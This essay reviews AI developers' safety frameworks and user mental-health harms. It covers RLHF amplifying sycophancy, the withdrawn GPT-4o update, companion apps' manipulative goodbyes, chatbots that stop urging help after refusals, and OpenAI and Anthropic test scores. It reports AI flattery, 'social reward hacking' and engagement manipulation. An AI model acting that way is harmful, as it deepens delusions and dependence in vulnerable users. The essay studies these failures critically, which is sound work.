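Chalkidis and Søgaard's version of this mechanism has five parts. Companies deal first with what the law already forbids, since they could face fines or lose a market. They also fix whatever makes customers distrust or dislike the product, such as false or offensive answers. Some harms, such as dependence, are harder to identify because they show only over many conversations, whereas a slur is visible in one reply. Both companies and academics prefer problems on which they expect quick progress. Finally, academics tend to follow the industry, which has most of the money, computers and talent.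 Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that this list rests heavily on their own perception, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, provide some direct evidence for the claim about revenue. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), the researcher Julian De Freitas reports that between 11% and 20% of users said an explicit goodbye when leaving, depending on the data, and that on some apps more than half did so after long conversations. He and his colleagues found that the use of emotional manipulation at that point to keep people engaged was "already highly prevalent on these apps".

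Whether the same incentive applies to ChatGPT or Claude is less clear. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly price and talks all night costs more to serve than one who asks two questions a day. But the heavier user is probably also less likely to cancel, so the incentive may still exist, though it is weaker than in a business that sells companionship.

Liability, at least in its simple form, does not explain well which harms the frameworks list. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, before the laws that now require them, and they covered pandemics and runaway AI, which had not led to any lawsuits against chatbot makers. In 2024, a mother sued the companion company Character.AI over her son's suicide, alleging that its chatbot had contributed, which the company denied. If the lists simply followed liability, suicide should have been near the top by 2025. A critic could reply that companies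 avoid listing a harm because a written promise creates liability, and the penalties in New York's law give that reply some force. But if liability can explain both why companies list a harm and why they omit it, no list could count as evidence against the theory.

More specific predictions would help test the theory. It would be strong confirmation if internal documents showed that staff had proposed a threshold for emotional reliance and executives had rejected it to protect usage. The theory would also gain support if companies that earn their money from businesses adopted such thresholds sooner than companies that depend on consumers. It would be weaker if a company adopted a threshold before any law required one, or knowingly released a less engaging model and accepted the loss. The delay to OpenAI's Astra model shows that a company will sometimes bear a large cost for an item on its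 list, but not how the item got there.

Safety frameworks may neglect harm to individual users partly because other harms are easier to test for. This is the most plausible part of the proposed explanation, and it doesn't assume that developers have bad motives. OpenAI openly requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Another explanation for this neglect is talk of AI catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editors thought that attention is limited, so each warning about extinction leaves less of it for people AI is already harming.

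Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate dangers, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read none. All four groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter, though not every experiment used all three measures.

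The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Every group in the third experiment rated the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones.

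In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

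That is a fair conclusion about public opinion, within limits. Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The immediate harms that worried people most were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the result extends to psychological harm only by analogy. It does fit the message tests by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups. In those tests, concern about AI rose when messages stressed nearby harms, including harm to mental health.

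But the experiments are weak evidence about what happens inside a company. A member of the public can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, whereas a company's executives have limited time to divide among the harms on their list. The claim matters more inside companies, and figures on how many staff and how much computing a company gives to each kind of harm, before and after an emergency like Astra's, would test it there. If work on users' mental health shrank whenever another danger grew, the critics would have a good case that crowding out happens in companies, even though it doesn't happen in the public's worries.

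### Blocking a model and ending a conversation

People who want companies to "gate" psychological harm may be asking for either a release gate or a rule that the model end a conversation when the user is in crisis. Someone can support one and oppose the other. A company might even use a release gate to hold back a model that ends such conversations too readily.

Some chatbots can already end a conversation, but for a different purpose. Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in "rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive user interactions", according to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*. A person who is thinking about suicide isn't abusing anyone, so the justification for ending the conversation would have to be that it is better for the user.

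There is a reasonable argument that relying on a chatbot for emotional support can harm users. A chatbot can't sit with someone or check whether they are safe, and it isn't accountable as a therapist is. It may also say something harmful at the worst moment. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people relied on chatbots more if the chatbot acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking, although the correlations were modest. A person who can always keep talking to a chatbot may put off calling a friend or a doctor.

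The main objection is that stopping abandons the person. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting damage "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They point out that a therapist who ends treatment without a transition commits a serious ethical wrong, because the patient may feel rejected and stop looking for help. In an emergency, a therapist may override a patient's wishes but stays with the patient. Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot explain its limits in advance, acknowledge the person's distress, say plainly which rule applies, and then offer a few safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the person trusts.

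Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis, supported mostly by theory and users' accounts. They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist. A company that never took on a patient arguably can't abandon one in the professional sense. But users can feel rejected whether or not the company has a professional duty to them, and some have little other support. In Varadarajan and colleagues' sample, 16.3% said AI was their only support, and 70% of these people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

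Clinicians' advice is less divided than the two arguments suggest, because a chatbot can refer someone to a human without ending the conversation. Mental health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care, since they thought a model's output was too unpredictable to rely on. One warned that someone given only a crisis number could feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". In a Psychiatric Times interview (2025), the clinician Whiteside suggested that a chatbot should offer to connect the person to 988, the American crisis line, keep giving calming steps during the call, and push harder for human contact the more distressed the person is. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for companies to build live routing to crisis lines and clinicians into the product, and to keep records so that outsiders can see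 where it failed.

Routing also has a problem, because the people at greatest risk seem to want it least. Varadarajan and colleagues asked their participants to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. Participants most preferred that the chatbot acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

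The researchers then compared the average rank of the three responses that kept the person talking with that of the three that offered resources or a handoff. The score runs from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or a handoff. It was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The last group was close to indifferent on average. Some people had concrete reasons for caution. One participant feared that if she went into hospital, nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's. People's preferences in a hypothetical case may not match what keeps them safe, but a handoff won't protect people who refuse it.

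Chatbots differ widely in what they do after such a refusal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at the start. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it through an average of 9.94 refusals.

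Few of the chatbots seemed likely to end the conversation. Apart from the three most persistent, they offered to continue it in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The researchers tested the models without the safety layers that a consumer app may add, so the apps may still end conversations abruptly. The more common failing was not asking what was stopping users from seeking help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged them to do so asked. The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what suicide prevention training teaches volunteers.

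These results suggest that a hard stop is the wrong remedy, since a chatbot can stay in the conversation and still try to get a person involved. They also make a release gate look more useful. Nepal and colleagues tested older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in every case. A company that compared each model with its predecessor would have caught the change before release. It would then have had to decide whether the change was bad enough to block the model, and nobody has yet tested how much persistence helps people to seek care.

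## The case that harm to users is a failure of alignment

Comparing a new chatbot with the old one can show that it treats vulnerable people worse, but not why. Some researchers trace the problem to training. They argue that a model that pleases users against their interests is misaligned in much the same way as one that cheats on a programming test, because both have learned to score well without doing what their developers wanted. If they are right, the people who design the training are responsible for addressing psychological harm, and a separate product-safety team would mostly be fixing problems that training had caused.

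The argument is mainly about sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of truth or the user's interests.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any reply by how much people would probably like it. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to its original version.

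People rate a reply as soon as they have read it, but its effects on the user's life come later, when nobody is collecting ratings. If a reply comforts a man but worsens his delusion over the following month, the training data will reflect only the comfort.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the standard model of such comparisons, the chance that people prefer one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the first reply's score minus the second's. Idealised training then scales each reply's probability in proportion to e^(β × score), where β is how hard the company optimises.

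Suppose the man who suspects his neighbours writes that their lights were on at 3 a.m. again. The model can flatter him by praising his instincts, or it can carefully suggest ordinary reasons for a light. The original model flatters him 30% of the time. People who compare the two replies choose the flattering one 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. Suppose also that a month later the careful reply leaves him one point better off on a wellbeing scale, and the flattering reply leaves him two points worse off.

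| Strength of training (β) | Flattering replies | Wins against the original model | Average effect on the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 30% | 50% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 39% | 51% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 76% | 55% | −1.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 57% | −1.9 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference among raters can become a nearly constant behaviour in the model. A company might not notice, because people prefer the new model in a direct comparison, which doesn't measure the man's wellbeing a month later.

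If only 40% of people had preferred the flattering reply, the same training would have made it rarer. The result also depends on how often the model flattered him before training. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7% at a β of 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement when a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. Most of the questions were factual, so the share could be quite different in emotional conversations, where raters often have no right answer to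 check against.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, but they haven't tested this.

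They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would flatter the man 30% of the time, as it did before the training. But the company would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe.

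Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the timing problem more directly in *RLHS*, using shopping advice. With a language model playing the customers, they trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the feature the customer needed. Then 200 real people tried the chatbots. Those who used the first rated it 3.74 out of 5 at the time, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their needs. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64%. The second chatbot scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 23%.

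The experiment shows that immediate approval can be a bad guide even to what users will think later, although buying the wrong television isn't a psychological harm. It also suggests simulating outcomes as a remedy, but the outcome of a purchase is far easier to simulate than a month of someone's mental health.

Users' early approval of a chatbot's warmth can also be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got relationship-seeking versions and others got more distant ones. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage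 had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. This does not show that the model harmed them, but a company that trained on first impressions would have overestimated how much people liked the warmer model over time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

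Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI with an update, later withdrawn, to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs signal also came from people rating replies to their own messages, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues suspect is the worst.

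OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update before launch generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements were positive, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

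OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

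*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites employees who said that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version prolonged conversations too much. The Decoder reports that management approved it to prioritise engagement, whereas OpenAI mentions only the positive signals from users. On either account, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to a warning from staff. The Decoder also reports that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

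OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would consider letting volunteers try some updates early. The promise is an important exception to the critics' claim that companies only monitor such harms. But it is not part of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did not name a score that would stop a launch. It also depends on managers listening to their testers, which they failed to do in April.

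### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't discount flattery much, which makes it matter more. The researchers first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

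The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

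People who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points in the same order. The effects were smaller in the live chat, the more realistic setting, but still considerable for one short conversation.

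Participants nevertheless preferred the model that gave them worse advice. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Neither making the replies less warm nor telling participants that an AI had written them weakened the effect on their judgement of the dispute, so a more neutral tone or a warning label probably wouldn't solve the problem.

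In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They also measured what people intended to do straight after one exchange, so the results reveal little about lasting harm. But the alignment argument depends mostly on the preference result, which is strong. A company that trained a model on ratings like these would reward it for making people worse at judging their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring audits for such model behaviour before release.

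### Aligning with a person who changes

Better ratings might not be enough, because a chatbot can change what its users want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research usually treats a person's goals as fixed and asks whether the AI serves them. But after a month of nightly conversations, the man may want help watching his neighbours and may give top marks to a chatbot that provides it, so that chatbot would be aligned with him by the usual test.

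Kirk and colleagues define socioaffective alignment as aligning AI with human goals while "accounting for reciprocal influence" between the system and the user's social and psychological life. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is a standard problem in AI safety, and the usual example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to earn more reward for cleaning up. Without anyone intending it, a chatbot might similarly use warmth or flattery to get longer conversations and better ratings, even when this harms the user's long-term wellbeing.

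Emotional attachment could also make it harder for people to modify or shut down an AI system when they need to, which is an older concern of alignment researchers. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak after a policy change and grief when a service closed. A company might hesitate to correct a model if it expected millions of customers to react this way.

To judge whether a relationship with an AI is good for someone, Kirk and colleagues suggest looking at three basic psychological needs:

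- competence, which may suffer if the AI always gives instant help instead of letting the person learn;
- autonomy, the ability to make choices that are really one's own, which Anthropic has also studied in real conversations;
- relatedness, the experience of belonging, which an AI companion might support or might displace.

People who make this case admit that autonomy is hard to measure. People change their minds in conversation all the time, and a test would have to distinguish those who were persuaded by a good reason from those who were worn down.

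Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want alignment research to promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare the field to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on mental illness before it began to study what makes a life go well. In their view, a model can follow every safety rule and still subtly harm users over years of use, for example by giving quick answers to people who would have gained more from working out the answer themselves.

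They would therefore add new measurements to the existing ones. A safety test might count a model's factual errors, while a positive test would check whether it admits uncertainty and resists a user's passing impulse. They would also measure "scaffolded success", meaning whether the AI helps someone finish a task while building the person's skill to do it without help. A chatbot would do well if a student's essays improved with its help and she could also write a better one alone.

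Most current benchmarks for flourishing score the reply to a single question, so they can't show any of this. Laukkonen and colleagues want long studies that follow users' mood, loneliness, skills and resilience. They also suggest quick substitutes for these slow studies, such as changes in how competent or autonomous a user feels. This seems risky, since a flattering chatbot could easily make people feel more competent than they are. A company that trained on those feelings might repeat the mistake it made with the thumbs-up button.

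### Objections

Many people will find this paternalistic. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic model, and a company that trains the sycophancy away is overruling them. Adults are free to choose friends who always take their side, so perhaps they should be free to choose a chatbot that does. This is more worrying when a few companies decide what is good for hundreds of millions of people.

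The objection is weak when applied to flattery. A chatbot that disagrees with a user doesn't stop him from doing as he likes, and a company that asks for users' opinions after they have seen the results still relies on those opinions. The company also has no neutral option, because training on immediate approval means choosing which of a user's wishes should count. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, for 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is a good reason to offer several personalities, but a user with delusions may choose the one that is worst for him.

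The objection is stronger against a chatbot that steers people towards a better life. Laukkonen and colleagues take it seriously and distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that others impose on them. A user could ask the chatbot in advance to challenge him when he gets suspicious. This would help people who know their own weaknesses, but the man who is already certain about his neighbours would never ask, and he might not regret the flattery even in hindsight. Helping him requires someone else to judge what is good for him, and a defender of the alignment view should probably accept that in severe cases.

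A separate difficulty is that people disagree about what wellbeing is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure, others with getting what one wants, with a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, or with virtue. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves call the goal of flourishing "currently poorly-defined". But many harms count as bad on nearly any of these theories, such as a delusion that leaves a man without friends or peace of mind. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can agree more easily on what a model should not do. That is enough for the argument about harm, but it also suggests that flourishing is better suited to guiding research and training than to deciding whether to release a model, since a company seems unlikely to withhold one for doing too little to make its users wiser.

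A sceptic could grant that sycophancy is harmful but call it bad product design rather than misalignment. Alignment researchers have mostly worried about capable systems whose goals their makers can't correct. GPT-4o flattered people because of choices OpenAI had made in training, and OpenAI was able to undo those choices. If "alignment" covers everything about a product that is bad for its customers, the word may become too broad to be useful.

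OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the model's sycophancy went against its developer's instructions, which is misalignment even in the narrow sense. Fixing the problem also depends largely on training. Experts told Fortune (2025) that solving it fully would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. There is less evidence that the damage spreads to other behaviour. After Liang and colleagues trained a model on immediate ratings of shopping advice, its score on an unrelated sycophancy test worsened only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.700.

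The replies don't cover a company that wants its chatbot to flatter people. A companion app built to keep lonely users talking may do exactly what its developer intended. Whether it is misaligned depends on whether alignment means serving the developer or the user. Better training methods won't help if the company is content with the result. The problem is then the business model, and the remedy would have to come from management or the law.

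On the alignment view, though, a company would need to test for accidental sycophancy at every update, even a minor one, because a small change to the reward signals can alter how a chatbot treats people. The safety frameworks don't account for this. OpenAI ran its checks for severe harm on models that might be at the frontier of capability, but it expected the April release to be a "fairly subtle update".

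## What companies now measure about users' mental health

OpenAI did not use any test of emotional reliance in deciding to release its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Six months later, it had such a test and published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many of its users show signs of serious distress. The company also announced there that it would add emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies" to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

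Later system cards make the charge of neglect easier to check because they show what OpenAI did when a new model scored worse than the old one.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version to October version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
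| Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o, in clinicians' judgement | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the small shares in the table amount to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional reliance. The groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

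To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to each kind of conversation, describing the warning signs and how the model should reply. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system then flagged users' conversations.

When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, for a total more than double the true number. A company can correct for such errors if it knows the error rates. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't publish error rates. It also gives no figures for earlier months, so outsiders can't tell whether the share of users showing these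 signs was rising.

OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. It therefore has no separate test for depression that slowly deepens over a year of conversations without any talk of suicide.

In automated scoring, the August version of GPT-5, the default model for hundreds of millions of people, gave an acceptable reply in only 27% of the difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had no such test when it launched that model and tested it only afterwards. The company had picked conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the figure doesn't mean that most users with delusions got bad replies. But it supports the critics' account of the period before October 2025.

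The improvement since then is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the automated scores suggest. OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to grade it, which could inflate the scores. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found a smaller gain, even though their baseline, GPT-4o, was older than the August version.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. An average over hundreds of replies can still be informative, but another expert might well have judged any single reply differently.

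### Two releases with lower scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 sixteen days after announcing the new standard tests. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of the two versions, scored lower than the October model on both tests. It scored 0.883 on mental health, compared with 0.944 for the October model, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.986.

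OpenAI called these declines slight, but they look larger when counted as failures. Unacceptable replies roughly doubled on the first test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on the second, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The new model still did far better than the August version, which scored 0.251 and 0.688 on the two tests.

The slower version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, improved on mental health but scored only 0.684, failing almost a third of the test. If OpenAI had a minimum score for release in November 2025, it was no higher than 0.684.

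OpenAI also ran A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant with real users before the full launch. The model seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both results was low. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate further.

By the following summer OpenAI had a harder test, in which another model plays a distressed user and adapts to whatever the chatbot says. A fixed script can't do this, and some problems appear only after many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT:

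| Test with simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The decline on self-harm was statistically significant, but the score on OpenAI's standard self-harm test barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. The company would have missed the problem without the simulated users.

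These scores measure individual replies, and a long conversation contains many. If a conversation has twenty replies and each one fails independently, a score of 0.967 means that about half of all conversations contain at least one unacceptable reply. At 0.901, the figure is 88%. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures lower, and OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty. But a seven-point drop in the score per reply can mean a much larger increase in a user's chance of getting an unacceptable reply during a conversation.

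OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

That explanation is reasonable only if the online experiments were large enough to find a problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If 1% of these got a bad reply, there would be one bad reply in every 200,000 messages, and an experiment with two million messages for each model would find about ten for the old model. If the new model were twice as bad, it would produce about twenty, and that difference could still be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiments in the card. It had admitted in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its online measurements have "wide error bars".

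GPT-5.5 Instant scored better on self-harm than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI can't argue that holding the new model back would have left people with a worse chatbot in that respect. The new model did have other benefits. It made about 60% fewer factual errors and did much better on a test of medical questions from clinicians. With users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808.

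In October 2025, OpenAI was already moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. It could perhaps have kept the June model for users who mentioned self-harm, at least until it understood what caused the lower score, and released GPT-5.6 Sol for everything else.

### Thresholds for biology and for mental health

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests with simulated users. OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its cyber capabilities, so the release decision never depended on its mental health results.

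OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful mainly because it shows two styles of testing side by side. In biology, OpenAI publishes a threshold for each test. A model that answers more than 31% of the questions on a virology troubleshooting test passes the threshold for High capability. In one test for the higher Critical level, a model predicts how well modified viruses will assemble. The threshold is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. These thresholds are only indicative, and the Safety Advisory Group also considers other evidence, but they let readers see how close a model came.

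OpenAI writes that it tests models for mental health without their outer layers of protection to make sure their behaviour "meets our safety bar". It may have a threshold internally, but it doesn't say what the threshold is, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that scored 0.901 passed easily or needed an exception.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before employees can use it widely. These examine how a model tends to behave, as the mental health tests do, so OpenAI can't easily argue that only dangerous capabilities suit a blocking test. The obstacle to a similar rule for self-harm therefore seems to be either that the tests aren't good enough or that the company isn't willing to be bound by them.

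OpenAI has continued to add tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, has a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench alongside the simulated users. OpenAI also reports that its voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.98 on self-harm, up from 0.72 for its previous voice system, in synthetic conversations designed to cause failures. Scores rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on emotional reliance and from 0.57 to 0.84 on mental health, which was the weakest of the eight categories for both systems.

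### Protections outside the model

A company can also protect users with systems around the model, which it can improve without waiting for a new model release. For example, ChatGPT may show a crisis line, suggest a break or encourage the user to contact someone they trust.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a system to detect danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation when a request might otherwise look harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

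The company says that safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and the second system would be much safer. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a chatbot could still act on a mistaken note about someone's past.

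For now the system covers only self-harm and harm to others. It would not help the man who talks about his neighbours every night unless he began to threaten them. Yet his problem grows over a month of separate conversations, which seems like the kind of case such notes could catch.

In a 2025 post, OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which a user threatens someone else, and may call the police if the danger is imminent. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This choice is defensible, but it leaves software to handle most of the response to self-harm, which is the more common kind of emergency.

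### Other developers

Anthropic published similar tests in December 2025. When a single message raised suicide or self-harm, its models replied appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time, up from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. In the hardest test, the model took over a real conversation in which an older version had already replied badly, and Opus 4.5 recovered in 70% of cases. Anthropic also reported that its newer models were much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1.

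These results fit OpenAI's experience that long conversations are harder. They don't include a score that would stop a release, and they don't cover everything that matters. A company could easily rate each reply as appropriate on its own even if the model stopped recommending outside help the first time the user refused it, as the later Claude Opus 5.5 usually did in Nepal and colleagues' tests.

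xAI, which makes Grok, is an odd case because it has set a numerical limit on a propensity. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. That is a lenient limit, and it doesn't apply to sycophancy. On xAI's test of sycophancy, the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to about 20% for Grok 4.1, which the company released in November 2025.

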